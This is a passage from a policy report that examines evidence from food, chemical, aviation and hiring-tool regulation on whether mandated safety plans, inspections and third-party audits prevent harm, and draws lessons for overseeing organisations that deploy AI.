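If disasters are too rare to measure a trend, regulators could track a more frequent event that predicts them. Everyday injuries are the obvious candidate because employers already record them and careless management might cause both injuries and explosions. If it does, the fall in worker injuries at RMP facilities would be an encouraging sign about the risk of disasters.

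The RMP data give limited support to the idea that worker injuries and major accidents have different causes. Worker injuries became less frequent between the two periods, while accidents that affected people outside the plant did not. If the two had common causes, both should have improved, although off-site accidents are rarer, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected. Different causes are also plausible because gloves, guard rails and training prevent many ordinary injuries but do nothing about a corroded pipe or a faulty pressure gauge. A plant can therefore lower its injury rate without touching the equipment that could cause a catastrophe.

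*Salmonella* testing had a similar weakness. The share of contaminated chicken fell substantially while illness stayed about the same. In both industries, the figure that improved was the easiest to count.

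## Inspection records and randomised trials of outside checks

Changes in outside checking may help explain why *Salmonella* in chicken rose and fell while firms' duty to plan stayed the same. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined how well inspectors checked firms' plans. Economists have also randomly assigned some firms to stricter checks to estimate what checking adds.

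### Seafood: one visit a year

When the FDA's HACCP planning rule for seafood processors took effect in 1997, the agency went from inspecting each processor about once every four years to inspecting it every year. GAO's *Federal Oversight of Seafood Does Not Sufficiently Protect Consumers* (2001) draws on a sample of inspection records from Seattle, New England and Florida, the three FDA districts that produce the most seafood.

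Inspectors usually examined one or two products per visit, even at firms that handled more. They came unannounced, and about 48% of the time the plant was not processing the chosen product that day, so the inspector read the paperwork instead. Inspectors were supposed to go back and watch the work, according to the FDA's manual, but they generally did not. District officials said they lacked the staff.

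The FDA's national figures for 1999 covered 2,470 products that needed a plan. Processors had no plan for 542 of them, and inspectors judged that 1,080 of the other 1,928 plans had serious deficiencies, such as leaving out a serious hazard or setting no proper limit at a control point. Two years after the rule took effect, only about a third of the products had a plan without serious deficiencies.

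The FDA pointed out that the share of firms whose plans had every required component rose from 31% in 1998 to 44% in 1999. It also pointed out that its grading was strict, since a plan failed if any one of five main components was inadequate. But 44% is also the share of the 1,928 existing plans that passed, so the figure seems to leave out products for which firms had no written plan.

Of the plans for cooked, ready-to-eat seafood, 40% lacked adequate limits for time and temperature. Without such limits, *Listeria*, a germ that can kill, may survive cooking. In about 30% of the sampled reports, inspectors found thermometers or similar instruments that staff had not properly calibrated.

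An inspector can also overlook the same hazard as the firm. Shark and swordfish can contain high levels of methylmercury, which damages the nervous system. Half of the 18 imported samples that the FDA tested in 1998 and 1999 reached or exceeded its warning level, and the agency told pregnant women not to eat these fish. Yet it advised processors and its inspectors not to treat methylmercury as a likely hazard, because most commercial species contain little of it and people seldom eat the species that contain the most. A processor that followed this advice could pass inspection with a plan that didn't mention mercury.

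Many firms escaped inspection because the FDA did not know about them. It had no register of seafood firms and looked for them in telephone directories, newspapers and state records. Its list included 250 fishing vessels that process their catch on board, but an official in one district thought 400 to 800 vessels there might be doing so. A regulator would find AI deployers even harder to count, because an organisation can start using a model without any visible change to its premises.

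Importers are the seafood businesses most like AI deployers, because they sell fish that foreign companies have processed. The FDA's rule made importers responsible for showing that the processor had followed HACCP, for example by keeping a copy of its plan or getting a certificate from the foreign government. GAO found that fewer than a third of the importers the FDA inspected had the required documents. Its figure does not separate importers who never asked from those whose suppliers refused, but in either case the importers did not get the information despite their legal duty. By 2004, GAO saw some improvement, and the FDA was inspecting more foreign firms.

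Enforcement was slow as well. The FDA's manual allowed 15 working days to approve a warning letter, the agency's main way of telling a firm about a serious violation. In 2000, 49 of 52 letters took longer, and the average was 73 days.

None of this proves that bad plans made people ill. The USDA had measured contamination in meat before its HACCP rule, but the FDA had no such baseline for seafood, so nobody could tell whether better plans made seafood safer.

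The shortage of inspections has persisted. In January 2025, GAO reported in *FDA Should Strengthen Inspection Efforts to Protect the U.S. Food Supply* that the FDA inspected an average of 917 foreign food facilities a year between 2018 and 2023, compared with an annual target of 19,200 derived from the law.

### Meat and poultry: inspectors who could not judge the plans

Meat and poultry plants had far more oversight. In 2002, FSIS had about 7,500 inspectors for some 5,000 plants and inspected the plants daily. But an inspector needs to know microbiology to judge whether a plan's cooking limit will kill enough bacteria. According to GAO's *Meat and Poultry* (2002), FSIS did not expect its inspectors to evaluate the science in the plans, because they lacked the expertise.

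In fiscal year 2001, inspectors recorded no HACCP violations at 55% of plants. FSIS officials were surprised. One said no plant is perfect, and another suggested that inspectors who found nothing for a year might not understand their responsibilities. The share of plants with no recorded violations ranged from 38% in the Minneapolis district to 66% in the Lawrence, Kansas, district, probably more because of differences among inspectors than among plants.

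FSIS's own follow-up reviews supported the officials' suspicion. At about 91% of the plants that reviewers sampled in three districts, inspectors had failed to record deficiencies in basic requirements. The plant often had no evidence to support its list of hazards.

Reviewers looked more closely at 47 plants that FSIS considered risky, most of which had failed two sets of *Salmonella* tests in a row. They found significant violations at 44 of them, and 42 of those had no complete hazard analysis. Fifteen of the 47 plants had not listed the germ that prompted the review as a likely hazard. One plant had identified a biological hazard in the animals it received and named the USDA's inspection as its control, although HACCP made the plant responsible for controlling the hazard.

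At ten of the plants with serious problems, inspectors had recorded no HACCP violations in the previous year. FSIS chose these plants because something had already gone wrong, so the results are weak evidence about the average plant. But they show that a plant could fail outside tests and have a badly incomplete plan while its daily inspector recorded no HACCP violations.

FSIS had few people who could judge the science. By mid-2002, it had reviewed 57 plants in detail, or about 1%. It had begun to appoint consumer safety officers with training in microbiology and statistics, but had only 32 of the 500 or so it might need. An official in the Albany, New York, district thought its five officers would need two to five more years to review plans at more than 800 plants. In the Alameda, California, district, two officers would need at least four years to cover more than 500 plants.

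These officers found many problems when they did visit, although they started with plants that showed signs of trouble. After they reviewed 59 plants in one district, FSIS suspended three, warned 17 that it would take enforcement action unless they made changes, and told 24 to reassess their plans within 30 days.

Some violations recurred after inspectors found them. GAO examined 1,180 violation records from 16 plants with frequent problems and counted 559 as repeats. FSIS could suspend a plant and then put the suspension on hold, which let the plant keep operating while it fixed the problem. FSIS guidance limited these holds to 90 days, but in three districts they lasted ten months on average. The USDA accepted GAO's recommendations but thought GAO had given FSIS too little credit for progress.

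### Company staff in place of line inspectors

Slaughterhouses are the closest historical case of a firm's own controls replacing an outside check. In a traditional chicken plant, several federal inspectors stand along the line, each inspecting up to 35 birds a minute. In 1997, the USDA announced a pilot, later known as the HACCP-Based Inspection Models Project (HIMP), in which plant employees would pick out defective carcasses and federal inspectors would check that the results met set standards. The USDA wanted to rely less on sight, touch and smell, and to send inspectors where the risk was greatest.

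The inspectors' union sued, and in 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that the law required federal inspectors, not company staff, to inspect the carcasses. The USDA kept the pilot going by putting one federal inspector at the end of each line.

GAO reviewed the pilot in December 2001 and concluded that flaws in its design compromised the chicken results. The plants had volunteered, and the pilot had no control group.

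In its own evaluation, published in 2011, FSIS compared the 20 chicken plants in the pilot with others and judged that the pilot plants did at least as well, including on *Salmonella*. In *More Disclosure and Data Needed to Clarify Impact of Changes to Poultry and Hog Inspections* (2013), GAO criticised FSIS for using data from two separate two-year periods instead of the whole pilot, which had run for more than a decade. GAO also doubted that FSIS could learn much about the whole industry from five hog plants.

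The USDA's inspector general was more critical of the hog pilot. A 2013 audit found that three of the pilot's five plants were among the ten plants with the most recorded violations, and that the pilot had brought no measurable improvement after about 15 years. But the violation count is hard to interpret, because inspectors who no longer sort carcasses have more time to look for violations elsewhere in the plant, and large plants have more violations recorded anyway.

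In 2014, FSIS opened a similar system to all chicken and turkey plants and predicted that it would prevent nearly 5,000 illnesses a year. In plants that join, employees sort the birds, one federal inspector looks at every carcass at the end of the line, and another moves around the plant to check records and take samples. FSIS had proposed to let the lines run at 175 birds a minute but settled on 140 for most plants after objections. At that speed, the inspector at the end of the line has less than half a second per bird.

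A 2019 rule did much the same for hogs and removed the limit on line speed. In 2021, a federal judge in Minnesota struck down the line-speed part because the USDA had not considered the danger to workers.

Critics of the change, including unions and consumer groups, argue that nobody can examine a bird properly in half a second and that companies do not have to give their sorters any standard training. FSIS replies that inspectors could never see *Salmonella* on a carcass, so their time is better spent on records and samples.

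FSIS is probably right about the limits of visual inspection, but this also limits what the case can show about replacing outside checks. The government cut back a check that was poor at finding the main hazard, but kept its laboratory tests and its power to stop the line. The evaluations give no clear sign that contamination rose as a result. They don't show what would happen if a plant ran on its own plan with no inspector present, because no plant in the pilot did.

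### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Governments that are short of inspectors often turn to private auditors. When a firm chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, because the firm can hire someone else next year if it dislikes the result. Honest auditors may then lose business to lenient ones, even if nobody pays a bribe.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial of environmental audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Highly polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state's environmental regulator. The trial randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed audit system, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors.

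Under the reformed system, plants could no longer choose their auditor. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate team repeated the measurements at some of the plants to catch false readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (mostly dust and soot). The share was 59% in independent measurements. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

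Plants with reformed audits also polluted less, with emissions 0.21 standard deviations below those of the other plants by the end of the two-year trial. That is roughly enough to move a plant from the 50th percentile of emissions to the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity.

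The trial introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so we cannot tell which had the largest effect. The auditors' task was also unusually simple. They measured what came out of a chimney and compared it with a legal limit, and a second team could repeat the measurement. Deciding whether a risk-management plan is adequate requires judgement, and two honest auditors may disagree, so repeat audits would be worse at exposing a lenient auditor.

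Among the American proposals for frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act is closer to the old Gujarat system, because developers would hire their own auditors and licensed verifiers. ARI's blueprint is closer to the reformed system, because it includes a central fund and the government would assign the verifier.

More frequent checks do not always help much. In the same state, members of the team also doubled the rate of government inspections at randomly chosen plants. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that compliance improved only slightly. Officials already used their own judgement to visit the worst polluters, and the extra, randomly assigned visits found fewer extreme violators.

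### Random inspections in California

California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selects some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 firms that the agency had inspected with 409 similar firms that were eligible but not chosen.

Relative to the other firms, the inspected firms' injury rates fell by 9.4% and their injury costs by 26%. The true reduction in injury rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 18%. There was no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or made firms more likely to close.

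California has required employers to have a written injury-prevention programme since 1991, so both groups had the same duty to plan. The 9.4% is therefore an estimate of what an inspection adds to a planning mandate. It does not show that the plans improved, because inspectors also enforced detailed rules about machinery, chemicals and other hazards.

Mendeloff and colleagues at the research organisation RAND studied the planning duty itself in *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (2012). Injuries later fell by more than 20% at firms that inspectors had cited for specific failures to carry out their programmes, such as not training workers or not investigating accidents. Firms cited only for lacking a written programme showed no such improvement.

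This comparison was not randomised, and inspectors who look closely enough to find a specific failure may also press the firm harder on everything else. Still, it fits the records from the food plants. Checking that a document exists is easy but seems to do little. There is better evidence for checking whether people do what it describes, which is harder.

### Outside audits of chemical plants

RMP, like PSM, generally lets chemical plants audit their own compliance. The 2024 amendments would require an outside auditor after a single reportable accident, meaning one with serious consequences such as deaths, injuries or an evacuation. Regulators could also order an outside audit if they found conditions that might lead to a release.

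EPA has repeatedly changed its position on requiring outside audits. In 2017 it required them after one accident, and in 2019 it dropped the requirement. In 2022 it proposed requiring them for facilities with two accidents in five years, and for some facilities with one. In 2024 it decided to require them after one accident for all facilities. Its February 2026 proposal would either abolish the requirement, or limit it to facilities with two accidents in five years and let it expire after ten years. EPA says these changes have created uncertainty for firms, and gives this as a reason to abolish the requirement.

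The agency's main argument is that it has no data showing that outside audits prevent accidents or improve compliance. It still believes that some facilities audit themselves badly. It has seen clear benefits from requiring outside audits in settlements with individual firms, and intends to keep requiring them in such settlements. But it doubts that these cases justify a general rule, and worries that a poor audit could divert a plant's staff from real hazards.

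The lack of data is unsurprising, because EPA repealed the 2017 audit requirement in 2019 and the 2024 one has yet to take effect. The Gujarat trial is evidence that the design of an audit system matters, but not that audits prevent chemical accidents. Cost does not seem to be the main obstacle. EPA estimates that its proposal would save firms about $235 million to $240 million a year, including $1.9 million to $7.5 million from changes to the audit rules.

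EPA's option to keep some audits would also loosen the conditions on the auditor. The 2024 rule bars people who work on an audit from taking a job with the company for two years after it. EPA would remove this restriction, partly because it may deter some of the few people who understand chemical processes well enough to do the work. Employees from the company's other plants could join the audit team if the lead auditor was independent. The company would no longer have to send the findings to its board's audit committee.

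The shortage of experts is a problem, as FSIS found with its consumer safety officers. But the job restriction addresses the same conflict of interest as the Gujarat reforms, because an auditor who hopes to work for the company next year has a reason to go easy on it now, whoever pays for the audit.

The Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, told EPA in May that its proposed chemical safety revisions were "a significant step backward", according to Safety+Health's *EPA's proposed chemical safety revisions would 'hinder' good practices, safety board says*. EPA has cited a decline in accidents between 2014 and 2023 as a sign that existing programmes are enough. The Environmental Protection Network objects in *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) that those years came before the main 2024 provisions and still included 335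 accidents with effects outside the plant. Spencer Fane reported that by August EPA had received about 31,000 comments and was still reviewing the proposal.

If EPA keeps a limited version of the audits, it plans to use the ten years to find out whether they work, partly by comparing facilities' accident records before and after an audit. That comparison would make audits look more effective than they are. A facility that has just had two accidents in five years has probably had bad luck as well as bad management, and would on average have fewer accidents in the next five years even without an audit. Of the 801 facilities that had a reportable accident between 2004 and 2013, 522 did not have another within ten years, although no general requirement for outside audits had taken effect.

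Few plants would be audited, also, since only 57 facilities had more than one reportable accident between 2019 and 2023. EPA would learn more by choosing at random, among all facilities that have had an accident, which must hire an outside auditor. Between 2014 and 2023, 757 facilities had at least one reportable accident, so a lottery over a similar decade would include more plants than the Gujarat trial did.

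## Accident investigations at firms that had plans

After a disaster, investigators can read the firm's plans, inspection records and emails, and question the people who worked there. They can often work out how a particular plan failed, which they cannot learn from counts of accidents or violations.

But investigators study only failures, and not all of them. If a hazard analysis leads a plant to replace a corroded valve and nothing explodes, nobody writes a report about it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) lists six accidents involving reactive chemicals that the agency had investigated since 2002, and notes that the full number is much larger. We therefore can't learn from accident reports how often plans fail, or whether firms with plans have fewer disasters than firms without them. Investigators also know how events turned out, so earlier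 warnings may look clearer to them than they did at the time.

### West Fertilizer: a chemical that was not on the list

On the evening of April 17, 2013, a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company, which stored and sold farm chemicals in the town of West, Texas. About 20 minutes after the first emergency call, roughly 30 tons of ammonium nitrate fertiliser exploded. The blast killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, injured more than 260 people and damaged more than 150 buildings, including a school that was empty at the time.

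The company had filed a risk management plan with EPA because it held more than 10,000 pounds of ammonia, a toxic gas. The 2011 version named toxic releases, equipment failure and earthquakes as major hazards, but not fire or explosion. It left out ammonium nitrate because EPA had never put that chemical on the RMP list. OSHA had not put it on the PSM list either. PSM covered ammonia, but OSHA at the time exempted businesses that earned more than half their income from selling hazardous chemicals directly to end users, in this case farmers.

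The danger of ammonium nitrate was well known. Explosions in Germany in 1921 and in Texas City in 1947 had each killed more than 500 people. In the early 1990s EPA considered listing reactive chemicals such as ammonium nitrate, but decided that it lacked an adequate technical basis for estimating the harm they could do off-site. The Chemical Safety Board urged EPA to cover reactive hazards in 2002, but EPA had still not acted when the West store exploded.

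Planning rules rely on a firm's knowledge of its own operations, but the company in West, Texas, planned only for the chemical on the regulator's list, so its plan left out ammonium nitrate, which was not listed. A duty to consider every serious hazard on the site would at least have required the company to consider it.

The company's insurers did not raise it either. One of them, Triangle, inspected the site every year from 2006 to 2009. It reported a corroded 440-volt wire, found no evidence of regular safety meetings, and dropped the company for not acting on its advice. But its surveys did not focus on the risk that ammonium nitrate could burn or explode. The next insurer does not seem to have inspected the site. Its lawyer told investigators that a $1 million policy did not call for much on-site work. The explosion caused about $230 million in insured losses.

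The firefighters did not expect an explosion. Federal law required local emergency plans to cover ammonia but not ammonium nitrate. As the fire grew, a fire captain advised the others to concentrate on cooling the ammonia tanks, the hazard the company had planned for. The ammonium nitrate exploded before they could start.

The Chemical Safety Board recommended that EPA and OSHA add ammonium nitrate to their lists. It argued that a duty to plan for the chemical would probably have made the company more aware of the danger and might have reduced that danger. The Board seems right to be cautious about the reduction, because the company might have neglected a second plan too. It had refiled its ammonia plan two years late, and it had ignored much of Triangle's advice for years before it lost its insurance.

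A more specific requirement might have achieved more. The board concluded that the store's wooden bins and lack of sprinklers plausibly contributed to the explosion. After a 2009 fire at another company's ammonium nitrate store in Bryan, Texas, that company's insurer required it to rebuild the store in concrete.

### Boar's Head: violations that kept coming back

In July 2024, health officials traced an outbreak of *Listeria* to liverwurst from a Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia. According to FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025), 61 people in 19 states fell ill and ten died.

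People eat liverwurst without cooking it, and *Listeria* can grow in a refrigerator. A plant that makes such ready-to-eat meat must therefore choose a way to control the germ, in addition to having a HACCP plan. It can treat the meat to kill *Listeria* after the main cooking step, use an additive or process that slows the germ's growth, or do both. It can also rely on cleaning alone, as the Jarratt plant did. If the cleaning failed, no later step in the plant would correct the failure.

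Virginia state inspectors, working at the plant for FSIS, often found it dirty, with meat and fat left on equipment from the previous day, broken flooring, and condensation dripping onto exposed meat. According to Meat+Poultry's *USDA reports Boar’s Head plant with ‘inadequate sanitation practices’* (2025), the plant had 69 recorded violations in the year to August 2024.

The Washington Examiner's *USDA flagged safety and health violations in Boar’s Head plant* reports that assessments in September and October 2022 had already described green mould, live beetles, leaking pipes and a rusty wall in the area where the plant made liverwurst. A company spokeswoman said that the USDA took no enforcement action afterwards. The food safety lawyer Bill Marler, in *Has FSIS been “asleep at the switch” since 2022?*, quotes the end of the 2022 assessment: "No follow up visit is necessary." More inspection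 records came to light in June 2026, and Beach (2026), in *Boar's Head inspection documents show years of safety problems preceded outbreak*, describes problems going back years.

The plant did correct violations, and had to restore clean conditions each time, but similar problems kept returning. An inspector could close a record once staff had wiped down a machine, even if the floor was still cracked or a leak still kept the room wet. GAO had found much the same at other meat plants in 2002. FSIS concluded that inspectors needed to ask whether repeated violations pointed to a wider failure, and that they needed better training and tools to do so.

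A test of the product finally stopped production. Maryland's health department found *Listeria* in an unopened package of liverwurst on July 25, and FSIS halted the liverwurst line the same day. By July 29, laboratories had matched the sample to the outbreak, and FSIS halted production at the whole plant. The company recalled more than seven million pounds of meat and closed the plant indefinitely in September. FSIS had taken 81 samples in the plant on July 24 and 25. Only one tested positive, from a pallet jack that moved between the raw and ready-to-eat areas, so even an intensive search of the right plant nearly missed the contamination.

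FSIS has since told inspectors to check every ready-to-eat plant each week for warning signs such as roof leaks, building work and positive tests by the company. It also decided to test for all *Listeria* species, because harmless ones thrive in the same conditions as the dangerous one. In October 2026 it announced that it would expand testing at deli counters (Beach, 2026, *USDA to expand testing at deli counters*).

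The weekly checks should help inspectors see patterns, but it is hard to say how serious a pattern must be before they should close a plant. Sixty-nine violations in a year look damning after ten deaths, but to judge how strong a warning they were, a regulator would need to know how many plants had similar records and no outbreak.

### Peanut Corporation of America: high marks before an outbreak

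The Peanut Corporation of America sold peanut butter and paste to other food companies. In 2008 and 2009, *Salmonella* in its products sickened at least 691 people, according to CIDRAP's *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009), and officials linked at least nine deaths to the outbreak. At the time, the FDA required HACCP plans for seafood and juice but not for peanut products. Customers relied on private auditors, who were supposed to review the company's food safety programme and its test results.

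In March 2008, AIB International rated the company's plant in Blakely, Georgia, "superior," with 910 points out of 1,000. A month later, a second auditor gave it 91 out of 100. AIB also rated the company's Texas plant "superior" that year, and investigators found *Salmonella* there in 2009.

According to AIB's own account in Food Engineering, seven of the company's tests came back positive for *Salmonella* in early 2008. The company tested again, got negative results and shipped the product. But bacteria are spread unevenly through food, so a negative retest does not show that the first result was wrong. The FDA concluded that the company had released products that had tested positive, and began a criminal investigation. CIDRAP's *Company officials silent as lawmakers air Salmonella outbreak* reports that a congressional committee published emails showing that company officials knew about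 positive tests.

The company itself hired AIB. 6abc reported that Representative Bart Stupak, who chaired the committee's hearings, called this an "obvious and inherent conflict of interest". The Gujarat trial showed how much damage that arrangement can do. Leniency may not be the whole explanation, though, because an honest auditor would also have missed the problem if the company had withheld the bad results. According to Perishable Pundit, a spokeswoman for Kellogg, one of the customers, said Kellogg was checking whether the auditor had looked at the plant's test results.

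Supermarket News reported that Kellogg relied on AIB's 2007 and 2008 audits of the supplier's Georgia plant and on test results from the supplier that showed no *Salmonella*. Kellogg said it would have dropped the supplier if it had known about the conditions there. Nestlé sent its own auditors to the supplier's plants in 2002 and 2006 and refused to buy from it.

Kellogg relied on what the supplier and its auditor reported, whereas Nestlé did its own checks. A buyer that wants to copy Nestlé needs people who know what to look for and a supplier that will let them in. Most hospitals would have to rely on what an AI developer and its auditor reported, as Kellogg did.

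### BP Texas City: falling injury rates

On March 23, 2005, workers were restarting a unit at BP's oil refinery in Texas City when a drum overfilled with flammable liquid. The liquid shot out of a stack and caught fire. The explosions killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

PSM required BP to plan for the hazards of the refinery's processes, including start-up. OSHA had made only one planned PSM inspection there, in 1998, although fatal accidents had happened at the refinery between 1985 and 2005. In the Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, a Chemical Safety Board investigator attributed the lack of inspections to a shortage of qualified inspectors and OSHA's policy of concentrating on sites with high injury rates.

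BP used the same measure to judge itself. An independent panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had cut its personal injury rates significantly before the explosion but had not emphasized process safety (preventing fires, explosions and large leaks) as much. Fox News' *Report cites unsafe conditions at BP refineries before deadly Texas City explosion* quotes the panel's view that BP had mistaken the improving injury rates for a sign that its processes were acceptably safe.

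Falling injury rates misled the company and gave the regulator less reason to visit. If a developer reported only minor, frequent errors in its AI system, a decline in those errors could give the same false reassurance about rare, serious ones.

The Chemical Safety Board blamed failings at every level of BP. It called on the company to appoint a board member with expertise in process safety and to adopt new measures of safety performance. It also called on OSHA to identify the plants at greatest risk of a catastrophe.

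The Baker panel partly avoided the usual weakness of accident reports by also examining refineries that had not exploded. It found "material deficiencies" in safety at all five of BP's US refineries, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. That makes it unlikely that Texas City was one badly run site in an otherwise careful company. It also means a refinery can have serious deficiencies for years without a disaster, which is one reason managers can overlook them. The fact that BP paid for the panel is no reason to doubt findings so critical of the company.

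### The Boeing 737 MAX: software that airlines did not know about

In the 737 MAX case, the hazard was in the aircraft that the airlines had bought. Airlines run safety management systems, in which they look for hazards in their own operations, train staff to deal with them and follow up incidents. These systems resemble the plans of food and chemical plants, but airlines do not design their aircraft.

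On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed about 12 minutes after taking off from Jakarta. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed about six minutes after take-off. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says* explains that MCAS was meant to act when the nose pointed too high and relied on a single sensor to detect this. A fault in that sensor could therefore set it off.

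The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft but had let Boeing employees do part of the certification work on its behalf. An international panel of regulators later concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work properly. The panel also found "undue pressures" on those employees, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). AVweb's *Review Panel* quotes the panel's view that delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the FAA is sufficiently involved.

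Investigators for the House transportation committee, working for its Democratic majority, were harsher. They blamed Boeing's engineers for faulty assumptions, its managers for a lack of transparency and the FAA for weak oversight. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) says they also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request. The case therefore counts against weak certification as well as against relying on users' plans, because the MAX was certified even though nobody outside Boeing had properly examined the system that caused the crashes.

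### Why no airline could plan for MCAS

Boeing left MCAS out of its flight crew manuals and tried to persuade regulators not to require extra simulator training, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*. Less training made the aircraft cheaper for airlines to run and so easier to sell. According to AirInsight's (2020) summary of the House findings, some people inside Boeing had worried about MCAS, but the company dismissed their concerns or did too little about them.

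An airline learns about hazards from manuals, pilots' reports and maintenance records. The manuals did not mention MCAS, and pilots had nothing to report because the software stayed inactive on normal flights. An airline's engineers could have found it only by studying the flight-control design, which Boeing did not share. The airline had no reason to ask Boeing about a system it had never heard of. A stricter planning law for airlines would not have helped, because even a conscientious airline could not have planned for a hazard it did not know about. A meat plant, by contrast, can plan for *Salmonella* from the farm because it knows that raw meat may carry it.

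A user can sometimes guard against a defect without knowing about it, as a pharmacist does by checking a chatbot's answers about doses. On the 737 MAX, the pilots were the last safeguard of this kind, because they could switch off the motors that MCAS used to lower the nose. Boeing assumed that they would respond to a fault in about four seconds. In Boeing's simulator tests, one response had taken more than ten seconds, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. Boeing relied on the airlines' pilots to control a hazard that it had not told the airlines about.

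A general safeguard works only if someone can see the effect, recognise it and stop it in time. The pharmacist has minutes and knows what a normal dose looks like, whereas the pilots had seconds and conflicting instruments. If a developer knew that its model gave dangerous answers in certain rare conversations and did not disclose this, the hospital could still catch the wrong doses, but it would probably miss the flaw in any conversation that staff did not review.

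Telling airlines about the hazard was not enough to prevent a second crash. In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots on how to respond if a faulty sensor made the aircraft push its nose down. The Ethiopian Airlines crash happened four months later. By then, airlines could plan for the hazard, but their pilots still had to overcome a fault that only Boeing could remove.

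Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, and the FAA did not let it fly again until November 2020. In the meantime, Boeing redesigned MCAS and dropped its opposition to simulator training. The FAA had an independent team of experts in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing evaluate the redesign, according to its *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). European regulators stopped relying on the FAA's judgement and reviewed the entire flight-control system themselves, according to the *B737 MAX Return to Service Report*. In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers of large passenger aircraft to tell the FAA about systems that can change the flight path without a command from the pilots.

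Most of these changes applied to the manufacturer or to the regulators that certify its aircraft. The airlines contributed mainly by training their pilots, which they could do properly only after Boeing explained what the software did.

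## Surveys and audits of organisations that govern the AI they use

Airlines could not plan for MCAS because they did not know it existed, but organisations that buy AI usually know they have it. Some regulators already require or expect these organisations to manage the risks, and US bank regulators have long issued guidance on doing so. Researchers and auditors in the United States have examined employers in New York City, hospitals and federal agencies. Most of this evidence shows whether an organisation tested a tool or filed a document, and very little shows whether the tool harmed anyone.

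### New York City's hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to employers that use software to score or filter job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Employers can be fined $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation.

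The auditor calculates how often the tool favours each sex and racial group. Suppose it passes 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The "impact ratio" for women is 42% divided by 50%, or 0.84. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and go on using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply. Like the Massachusetts toxics act, the law makes firms study a problem without making them fix it. The hope was that applicants would avoid employers with biased tools, which would push employers to choose fairer ones.

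For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audits posted by 18 employers and notices to candidates posted by 13. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, or may still have been waiting for an auditor. Others may have commissioned an audit and kept it private, or posted it where the students did not find it. Only some of these would be violations, and an outsider can't tell which explanation applies, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

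An employer can also decide that the law does not cover its tool. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgement. Two employers could therefore use the same software and have different legal duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

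### What the bias audits left out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found nine ratios below 0.8 among 386, but each audit contains many ratios, so a small share of low ones can appear in a large share of audits.

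The published ratios may also be wrong. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants. In the example above, suppose the tool also rejected 20 applicants who had not stated their sex. If all 20 were women, the tool passed 42 of 120 women, or 35%, and the ratio falls from 0.84 to 0.7. Gerchick and colleagues made this worst-case calculation wherever an audit disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, the share was 28%.

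The law also lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can therefore post an audit that contains little or none of its own data, even though employers set different cut-off scores, which affect who gets through. About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of data from real applicants. At least one auditor had generated the scores with a random-number function, so they could not show how the tool treats people.

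Most employers rent these tools from software companies. According to Wright and colleagues, neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to a tool's training data or inner workings. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access and what evidence to collect. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio from the outcomes alone, but would need more information to work out why a tool disadvantages a group.

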